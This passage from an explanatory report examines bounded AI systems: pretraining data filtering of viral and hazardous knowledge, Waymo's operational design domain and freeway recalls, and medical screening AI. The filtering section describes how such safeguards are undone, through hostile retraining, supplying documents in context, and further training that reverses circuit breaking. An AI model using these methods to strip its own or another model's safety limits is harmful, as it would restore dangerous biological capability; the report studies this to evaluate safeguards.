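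Nobody has trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 with the viruses included, so the size of the loss is unclear. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison with a different family of models, which learn from protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in language models.

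The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered models improved too. One test compared predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On this test, the filtered models therefore improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, even though Maiwald and colleagues had tried to keep viral proteins from them. A safety threshold concerns what a model can do, so a large enough filtered model might cross it even if an unfiltered model of the same size performs far better.

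Filtering out data on some viral families had little effect on how well the models handled the others, which suggests that a model needs data on a particular family to become good at it. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict access to the most dangerous data, but it also means that a filter protects only against the dangers its designers thought to list.

### Putting the knowledge back

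A limit built into a model has to withstand attempts to remove it, especially when the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download and retrain the model. Filtering the training data holds up better than the alternatives. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as earlier safeguards could. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would undo their filter.

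Maiwald and colleagues found that retraining their protein models on the missing material restored nearly all of the lost ability with modest computation. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also take little computation for anyone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that computation is no great obstacle but think that obtaining the text may be, since assembling good material on a hazardous subject takes expertise. That argument is plausible for language models but much weaker for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed more computation to recover the ability, so computation might become a serious barrier for much larger ones.

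Retraining isn't always necessary. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and gave the filtered models a passage that contained each answer. The models then did well. Their ignorance had not affected their ability to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, draws the same lesson for models with online search tools. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model impaired its use of such passages, but no combination of defences withstood hostile training and supplied documents together. (If the documents are that easy to find, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person could read them without the model's help.)

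### Specialised models against general ones

A limited model also has to be good enough at its job. Some recent comparisons favour specialised models over general ones, mostly on classification tasks.

One such task is deciding whether a patient's genetic variant is likely to cause disease. *Beyond the Black Box* compares several predictors on variants of ACVRL1, a gene linked to an inherited disorder of the blood vessels. The score is the probability that a predictor ranks a random harmful variant above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. AlphaMissense, a specialised predictor of the effects of mutations, scored 0.935. Evo 2, which is general for a genetics model and had no extra training on this gene, scored 0.708. Two classifiers built for this one gene scored 0.903 and 0.925, so specialising further brought no visible advantage over AlphaMissense. But only 39 variants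 had scores from all the main predictors, and just 11 of those appeared harmless. On a larger set of 309 variants, Evo 2 scored 0.797. The comparison suggests that specialised predictors are ahead, but it is far too small to show by how much.

Rathi and Radford needed a classifier to recognise medical words in context. They tested ModernBERT-large, a general text model with 395 million parameters, against small models that they trained themselves. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of medical words it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On held-out educational web text, ModernBERT-large scored 0.812 and a custom model with 65 million parameters scored 0.834. Larger custom models of a different design reached 0.894. Rathi and Radford credit specialisation in the domain, but by their own figures most of the gain came from the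 design. When they made half of a model's training text medical, its score rose by 0.004 on one set of test texts and fell by 0.003 on the other.

Chen and colleagues also had to choose between a general model and a specialist when they built their filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model working from written instructions, identified harmful documents slightly better than a much smaller model trained for the task, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94. But the test documents were synthetic. On real training data, filtering with the small model alone reduced dangerous knowledge, while filtering with Claude as a second check on the small model's decisions did not. Claude was also too expensive to run over the whole collection, which would have been enough reason to choose the small model.

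Like protein prediction, these jobs have a fixed kind of input and plenty of examples to learn from. General models do better at more varied work. They led in mathematics and coding when Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025, and OpenAI's claims about protein design suggest that they are also gaining on narrow models in some of those models' own specialties. A hospital or laboratory may well choose a narrow classifier because it is cheap and accurate. It is much less likely to choose a narrow assistant for work that keeps changing, unless safety is a factor in the decision.

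### What a limit costs, and how to show that it holds

When a body of knowledge has a reasonably clear boundary, developers can build a real limit into a model with little loss of ordinary ability. A major drawback is that they must decide what to filter before training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that filtering requires large datasets, a lot of computation and access to the training process, so a customer cannot add it to a finished product. If the developer leaves a topic off the filter list, fixing the omission thoroughly means training the model again.

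Filtering also hurts legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher may need the viral knowledge that a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave hazardous knowledge out of its model and connect the model to a restricted database for trusted users only. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, which steers the hazardous knowledge into a small set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters for the public and keep them for approved users. This avoids the tangling that Michaud and colleagues found, because the developer decides in advance which parameters will hold the knowledge.

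No such division is available when the useful skill and the dangerous one are nearly the same. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as a case that data filtering has not solved. Bagiński's software agent is a clear example of this overlap.

Even when a model lacks an ability, that is hard to prove. One correct answer is enough to show that the model has the ability, but any number of wrong answers shows only that these testers failed to elicit it with the questions they used. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attacks on the filtered models can establish only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, because somebody else might find a better attack.

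These tests can't settle whether a model knows a subject, whether it scores above chance or at chance. In the standard set of biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also taught their filtered models false biology, expecting scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the models had learned enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

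Hostile training is a more informative test of whether a model lacks an ability. If a little training brings the ability back, it was probably there all along, but if recovery takes about as much work as teaching the subject from nothing, the model probably lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a step towards safety cases based on what a model cannot do. Results between these extremes are hard to interpret, because a model that knows a lot about neighbouring subjects may learn the missing one quickly.

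Developers also cannot infer from the contents of the training data that a model is ignorant of a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from fragments of French in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether dangerous abilities could emerge in a similar way from data that a filter has classified as harmless.

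A claim that a model lacks some knowledge also holds only for a particular setup, because it fails if someone can retrain the model or give it the right documents. A developer can prevent retraining by keeping the weights secret, and can make the documents harder to supply by withholding search tools and screening what users submit, but these measures are forms of confinement. Bagiński argued that confinement works only on a model with limited capabilities. The filtering experiments suggest that keeping a model's capabilities limited also requires confinement.

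## Driverless taxis and the operational design domain

Makers and regulators bound a driverless taxi mainly by confinement. They restrict the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may drive, which together form its operational design domain, but they don't try to limit what it knows. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has taken this kind of bound further than anyone else. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Unlike AlphaFold, they act on the world directly, so a driving error can kill someone before anybody has time to intervene.

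### How California draws the boundary

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the scale engineers use to grade driving automation. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain that a Level 4 vehicle drives without a human driver, but only under specified conditions. Nobody claims that it can drive outside those conditions.

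California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) let Waymo widen those conditions in steps. From 2014 the company could test its cars with a person ready to take over, and in October 2018 it received the state's first permit to test without one. Stumpf (2018), in *Waymo Issued California’s First Permit to Test Driverless Cars on Public Roads*, reports that the permit covered five towns around Palo Alto, by day or night, in weather no worse than fog and light rain, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. La Opinión's *El DMV autoriza a Waymo a probar vehículos sin conductor en California* (2018) lists the requirements for such a permit. Companies had to test the cars first in controlled conditions that resembled the planned area, monitor them continuously, give passengers a two-way link to the company and train the remote staff. They also had to report every crash within ten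 days and report yearly on each time the automation disengaged.

The third step, in 2021, was a permit to charge the public for rides. An applicant had to identify the operational design domain and describe common conditions in which the cars could not operate, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service*. Passenger service also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The bounds differed by company. Waymo could use roads of up to 65 miles per hour in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties. Cruise could operate only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour.

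In November 2025 the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and roughly the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). But a permit sets only the outer limit, and for years Waymo kept to a tighter one. Its 2018 test permit already covered highways, yet Teoh and colleagues note that the company ran no driverless cars on freeways between 2021 and 2024.

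### Stopping and asking for help

Stumpf explains that when the software cannot interpret a situation, the car comes to a safe, complete stop until it can determine how to proceed, and automatically contacts the company's support staff. Staff can then give it information about an unusual scene. The industry distinguishes this remote assistance from remote operation, in which a person drives the car from a distance. Waymo describes its arrangement as assistance, credits it with part of the company's growth, and says an independent audit found it in line with the industry's best practices.

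The fallback stop makes the cars partly interruptible in Bagiński's sense. On a quiet street, stopping is usually a reasonable response when a car can't handle a situation. It is a worse response in a fast freeway lane, and it can cause further problems when many cars stop at once, as happened in San Francisco when Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power outage. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the shutdown among several earlier problems.

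The larger weakness is that the car's software has to detect that something is wrong. If it misreads a scene with high confidence, nothing prompts the car to stop or request help. Remote staff can help with the problems the software detects, and the permit requires continuous monitoring to catch the rest, but someone watching remotely may have only seconds to react.

### How many miles are enough?

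Evidence that a car is safe consists largely of things that didn't happen, so it takes some statistics to say what a clean record is worth. Suppose that a car has the same small chance *p* of a failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without any failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

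$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

and since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure support the claim that failures happen at most about three times in a thousand, but no stronger claim.

Turned round, the rule says how long the clean run must be: *n* = 3/*p*. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, made this calculation for the RAND Corporation in 2016. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to cover

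$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, supposing that it equalled the human one, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are easier because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million clean miles would do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety against deaths by test-driving alone before releasing the cars. The difficulty of testing for very rare failures is not peculiar to cars.

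By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash came after June, but if the San Francisco and Arizona deaths count, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper bound is about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate. There is too little evidence about deaths, as Waymo says, so this bound doesn't suggest that the cars are dangerous.

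The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a bounded car, because it covers every kind of road. Kalra and Paddock point out in a footnote that vehicles limited to certain conditions need a benchmark for those conditions. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile in those conditions than they do nationally, it takes more than 275 million miles to show that the car is as safe as they are.

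### The record on city streets

Lesser injuries allow a real comparison. In Waymo's data to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the company reports a reduction of 95%, which works out at about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The reduction is greatest at intersections, where Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. It is much smaller for rear-end collisions (88 against 169), which careful driving does less to prevent when the car is the one in front.

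The human rate of 3.77 is an estimate. Waymo's researchers take crashes from police reports and miles from state records for the counties where the company operates, excluding freeways and all vehicles other than passenger vehicles. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate. They then adjust for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

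Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and until mid-2025 this included contacts too trivial for most people to report. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the narratives of all the incidents and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, again without freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 60% to 75%.

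Two methods with different weaknesses both show that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers. Their estimates of the difference vary, mostly because they use different crash rates for human drivers. The table compares estimates of human injury crashes per million miles. Its second column divides the IIHS figures by 0.68, which approximates Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes.

| City | Humans, Teoh and colleagues | The same, with unreported crashes added | Humans, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars |
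|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

Unreported crashes explain nearly the whole gap between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but little of it in San Francisco. There, the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's covers the city and gives more weight to the parts where its taxis are busiest. Waymo's is probably the fairer comparison, since crossing central San Francisco is harder than driving around its suburbs, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the choice of benchmark. Even on the second column, Waymo's cars had 64 to 75% fewer injury crashes in every city, so they had an advantage on either benchmark.

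Some of that advantage has little to do with skill. About half the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down 82%. The human average also includes drunk, distracted or aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not make a car "safe", because the average reflects how people actually drive rather than how well a person could.

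The most common objection is that Waymo's miles come from favourable conditions, and it has some merit. None of the cities in the data gets appreciable snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage figures to correct for this difference. Not all of the conditions were easier, though, since 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that they are probably much safer than people in most driving conditions, but only where they are allowed to operate today.

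This qualification is less damaging to a bounded system than it sounds. A permit to drive in Phoenix requires evidence about driving in Phoenix, and that evidence is good. The qualification becomes a serious objection when someone uses the same record to justify driving elsewhere.

### Onto the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Within six months its cars were driving into roadworks, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, which draws on a notice published by NHTSA. Cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in six incidents in Phoenix, and seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area in May. According to the notice, the software failed to recognise the construction zone,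 or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said that his car sped up among the construction signs with police in pursuit, and that he expected to die.

Waymo took its cars off freeways and in June recalled 3,871 of them, which meant updating their software. The cars began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

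The update did not solve the problem. According to the car blog AutoSpies (2026), Waymo's next filing with NHTSA lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case that the DMV cited, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding traffic back. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

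On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that the new incidents came despite an earlier restriction and the company's corrective measures. The ban has no end date, and before it can be lifted Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The company then voluntarily withdrew from freeways in its other markets. It still runs its service on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

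Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the recall for closed lanes had no remedy yet, so the interim measure is to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a car had correctly stopped for an officer at an intersection in May. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the way ahead looked clear, and the car moved forward into a collision. A human driver would remember that the officer was still there, which illustrates Aguirre's warning that driving is a less narrow task than it looks.

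### What the street miles could not show

The record on city streets was large, public and mostly favourable, but it gave almost no warning of any of this. Both comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways. Street miles can't make up for the missing freeway miles, because the rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same chance of failure, and city streets have no closed ramps that lead into a work zone at 60 miles per hour. Whatever the total on Waymo's website, the company had close to zero miles relevant to that hazard when its freeway service began.

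Even the freeway miles are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the formula also assumes that failures are independent, and Waymo's cars run the same software. Seven of them entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in May, and three entered the closure near Burlingame. When a human driver misreads some cones, the next driver may well read them correctly, but a car running the same software is likely to repeat the error. A hundred cars passing one well-marked closure are therefore closer to a single trial than to a hundred.

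A software fix raises a similar problem because, strictly, a changed system needs a new safety record. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions, and researchers commonly do the same for other safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall effect on road safety, but it gives only weak evidence that a particular repair has worked. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they had passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and it said that an update in November had already fixed the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin recorded at least five violations after the update. NHTSA has now opened an inquiry into whether the remedy failed, and most of the violations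 that prompted the inquiry came after the remedy, according to The Straits Times.

The buses were on ordinary streets, inside the domain where Waymo's record is best, but a crash count does not include near misses. It would also have left out the closed-lane incidents, since Waymo reported no collisions there. Eleven incidents without a collision are still compatible, at the same 95% level, with a chance of collision as high as 24% per incident (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/*n* for so few trials). The DMV was therefore right not to wait for someone to be hurt.

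Before it releases new software, Waymo relies on its safety case, which groups the possible hazards, sets a standard for each and assembles evidence that the car meets it. After release, it uses the crash record as a check. Some of the evidence in the safety case comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software would have avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. Simulation is a sensible way round the RAND problem, but it can only test the situations that someone puts into it. Waymo's cars returned to the freeways in July after a recall about construction zones, and drove into construction zones again in October. So either the tests of the repair did not resemble real closures closely enough, or the standard for passing them was too low.

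Some edges of an operational design domain are lines on a map, and software can enforce them almost perfectly by never planning a route across them. Others, such as roadworks, floods and police officers, move about, and the car has to see that it has reached one. The bound then depends on the same perception whose failures it is meant to contain. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo added weather restrictions to its maps after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Keeping the cars off all freeways works in the same way. The rule is crude and excludes a lot of harmless driving, but the software can follow it without having to interpret traffic cones.

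The episode is also encouraging, because people noticed the incursions before anyone died and the regulator withdrew one part of the domain without closing the rest. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 allow such targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker. A regulator that can only permit or forbid a whole service has reason to hesitate, because a ban would also end the street driving that seems to prevent injuries. Here the regulator could reverse the expansion onto the freeway, where the taxis were not reliably interruptible, and keep the part of the domain supported by good evidence.

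### Adoption, cost and rivals

People want the service. Waymo says it provides over half a million rides a week, and Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas with the service. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* reports that the company adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Waymo plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and in Toronto in 2028.

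Confinement slows Waymo's expansion and makes its service less useful. Eleven years passed between the first Californian test permit and the first passenger on a freeway there, and in each new city people must first drive the cars by hand to map it. Engadget points out that without freeways a ride in California may take a different route and more time, and compare worse on price with Uber or Lyft. That very likely matters to someone going to the airport, though it may not to someone going across town. Waymo's driverless competitors are also confined to particular places and conditions, so its popularity, like AlphaFold's, has not been tested against an unbounded competitor.

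The existing competitors take different approaches to safety. Tesla's taxis do not use lidar, the laser ranging that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox use. Tesla recently moved its closing time in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said publicly that the company would not yet run later because pets are hard to see at night. Zoox builds its vehicle from scratch instead of adapting an existing car. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that there is too little data to say which technology is safest.

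Tesla's cars have driven too few miles without supervision to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They had driven 380,000 by July 2026, according to Electrek. Even if they had had no crashes worth reporting to the police, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their crash rate at about 8 per million miles, twice the human rate in the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company published adequate mileage figures, and the law does not require companies to do so. They recommend making mileage reports compulsory, by month and place.

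So far, the market has not obviously rewarded haste. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later obtained a consent order because Cruise had not fully reported the crash. Each event led to the end of the company's programme. Crashes are visible and usually easy to trace to a company, so a robotaxi company has a strong commercial reason to stay within its bounds. That pressure has not kept every company off the harder roads. In the same weeks that Waymo left the freeways, the truck developer Aurora announced that it would add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora is aiming for 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

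## Medical AI from screening trials to prescription renewals

A medical mistake can stay hidden for months, whereas people usually notice a driverless taxi's serious mistake within seconds. A missed eye disease, or a renewed prescription that a doctor would have changed, looks routine until the patient gets worse. Medicine therefore relies on trials, in which researchers look for such mistakes.

Three bounded medical systems have reached patients on very different evidence:

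| | Diabetic eye screening | Breast screening | Prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | US primary care clinics, since 2018 | Sweden, in the MASAI trial | Utah, since January 2026 |
| What the AI decides | Whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist | How many radiologists read an image, and what to point out to them | Whether to renew an existing prescription |
| What people decide | The diagnosis after referral, and any treatment | Whether to recall the woman for more tests | At first every renewal, later only the cases that the AI passes on |
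| Main evidence | A trial against expert grading, before approval | A randomised comparison with ordinary screening | Agreement with doctors, collected during use |

The two screening systems can only read images. The Utah service, run by a company called Doctronic, uses generative AI that talks with patients, and it is narrow mainly because rules restrict what it may do.

### Diabetic eye disease

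Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of American patients have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary clinic do the screening. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and one program checks that their quality is sufficient. A second program detects signs of damage, such as small haemorrhages, and combines them into a single result. Patients with more than mild disease go to a specialist, and the rest should be screened again in a year.

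*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise the system, the first autonomous diagnostic AI to be authorised in any field of medicine. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. To check the AI's results, a specialist reading centre graded wider, more detailed images of the same eyes.

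The system flagged 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). The goals were 85% and 82.5%. The uncertainty range for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the goal. Forty participants lacked an expert grading, and if the AI had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical system had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the tougher expert standard and partly to the photographers, who were clinic staff with four hours of training. A developer who had tested only on the laboratory images would have expected about a quarter as many misses.

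What these percentages mean for patients depends on how common the disease is. If *N* people take the test and a share *p* of them have the disease, then

$$\text{missed cases} = N \times p \times (1-\text{sensitivity})$$

$$\text{false alarms} = N \times (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

The trial recruited some people because they were more likely to have retinopathy. Among the 500 other participants whose results could be analysed, 97 (19.4%) had it. At that rate, 1,940 people in 10,000 would have the disease, and the system would miss 12.8% of them, or 248. It would also wrongly flag 9.3% of the 8,060 people without it, or 750. The second column below repeats the calculation for a hypothetical clinic where only 5% have the disease.

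| Per 10,000 people | 19.4% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 1,692 | 436 |
| Missed | 248 | 64 |
| False alarms | 750 | 884 |
| Share of flagged people who have the disease | 69% | 33% |

So with the same accuracy, the device would be right about most of the people it flags in one clinic and wrong about most in the other. A regulator who approves a test based on its sensitivity and specificity therefore also has to specify who should take it. The FDA limited this device to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

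The errors are also fairly easy to correct. A false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist, who examines the patient before treating anything. The system flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and a missed moderate case may be caught at the next screening. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for that to help, provided the patient returns. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists examining eyes themselves caught 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Without the system, many patients would not be examined at all.

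People can still misunderstand what a narrow test covers. The system did not test for glaucoma, and it did not flag six of the eleven participants who had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of the disease. A patient who hears that the eye test found nothing may well skip the broader examination that would have caught glaucoma.

### Why approval did not fill the clinics

The maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). That is not many for a country where over thirty million people have diagnosed diabetes (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*).

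Some of the reasons can be seen in the trial. A clinic needs a special camera and someone trained to use it. About 35% of participants needed more than one attempt at the photographs, and nearly a quarter needed drops to widen their pupils. None of this is serious for the patient, but it takes up staff time and a room that the practice could use for other work. Payment was also a problem, because American insurers had no billing code for a machine-read retinal test until 2021. The clinic pays for the camera, but most of the benefit goes to patients who keep their sight years later and to whoever would have paid for their care.

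The maker removed one obstacle by contractually accepting liability, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. It has also developed a version, LumineticsGo, that works with a cheaper handheld camera and one photograph per eye. These photographs cover less of the retina and have less contrast, so the old trial doesn't show how well the new version works.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

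In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and there are not enough radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether one radiologist with AI support could replace two in most cases. It randomly assigned women in the national screening programme to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the two groups of women, so there is little room for the argument over benchmarks that surrounds Waymo's record.

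The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It could not clear or recall a woman by itself.

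Removing a reader could cause the programme to miss more cancers, so MASAI used a non-inferiority design. This kind of trial tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than an agreed margin, rather than whether it is better, as an ordinary trial does. The design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as saving radiologists' time.

Suppose the margin is a 20% rise in missed cancers. If the trial's uncertainty range runs from 30% fewer to 10% more, the AI passes, because even the worst plausible result is within the margin. If the range runs from 45% fewer to 25% more, the AI fails because the worst plausible result is outside the margin, even though the midpoint is the same. An AI therefore can't pass merely because a trial too small to detect harm found no significant difference. The size of the margin depends on how many extra missed cancers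 people would accept for the time saved, which statistics can't determine.

The trial's first safety analysis applied similar reasoning to detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and ordinary reading found 5.1. The ratio was 1.2, with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 1.5. This was not yet enough to establish an improvement, but it was good evidence that detection had not fallen. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

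In the later results, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports these figures and adds that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit, and it probably is. But finding more cancers can also do harm, because some tumours would never have caused trouble and treating them leaves women worse off.

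Interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due, are a better guide. If the AI helps to find dangerous tumours early, there should be fewer of them. There were 12% fewer with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result makes it unlikely that AI causes a large increase, which was the main safety worry, but doesn't show that it prevents any interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, rose significantly, by 6.7 percentage points, but catching extra harmless cancers would raise it too.

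Better reading may never eliminate most interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with such cancers, and the radiologists saw nothing suspicious in 69% of cases. AI software seems to detect something in a few such images, since in a Norwegian study it gave its top score to about 45% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers. But a high score doesn't show radiologists where to look, and two radiologists who see nothing may both decide not to call the woman back for further tests.

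MASAI does not show whether AI-supported screening saves lives, which takes much longer to find out. It also compared entire screening methods, so it cannot separate the effect of sending risky images to two readers from the effect of the decision support. The trial took place in one country's programme, with radiologists who had presumably trained without AI. Radiologists who use the software from the start may be better or worse at catching its mistakes.

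### When an approved system changes

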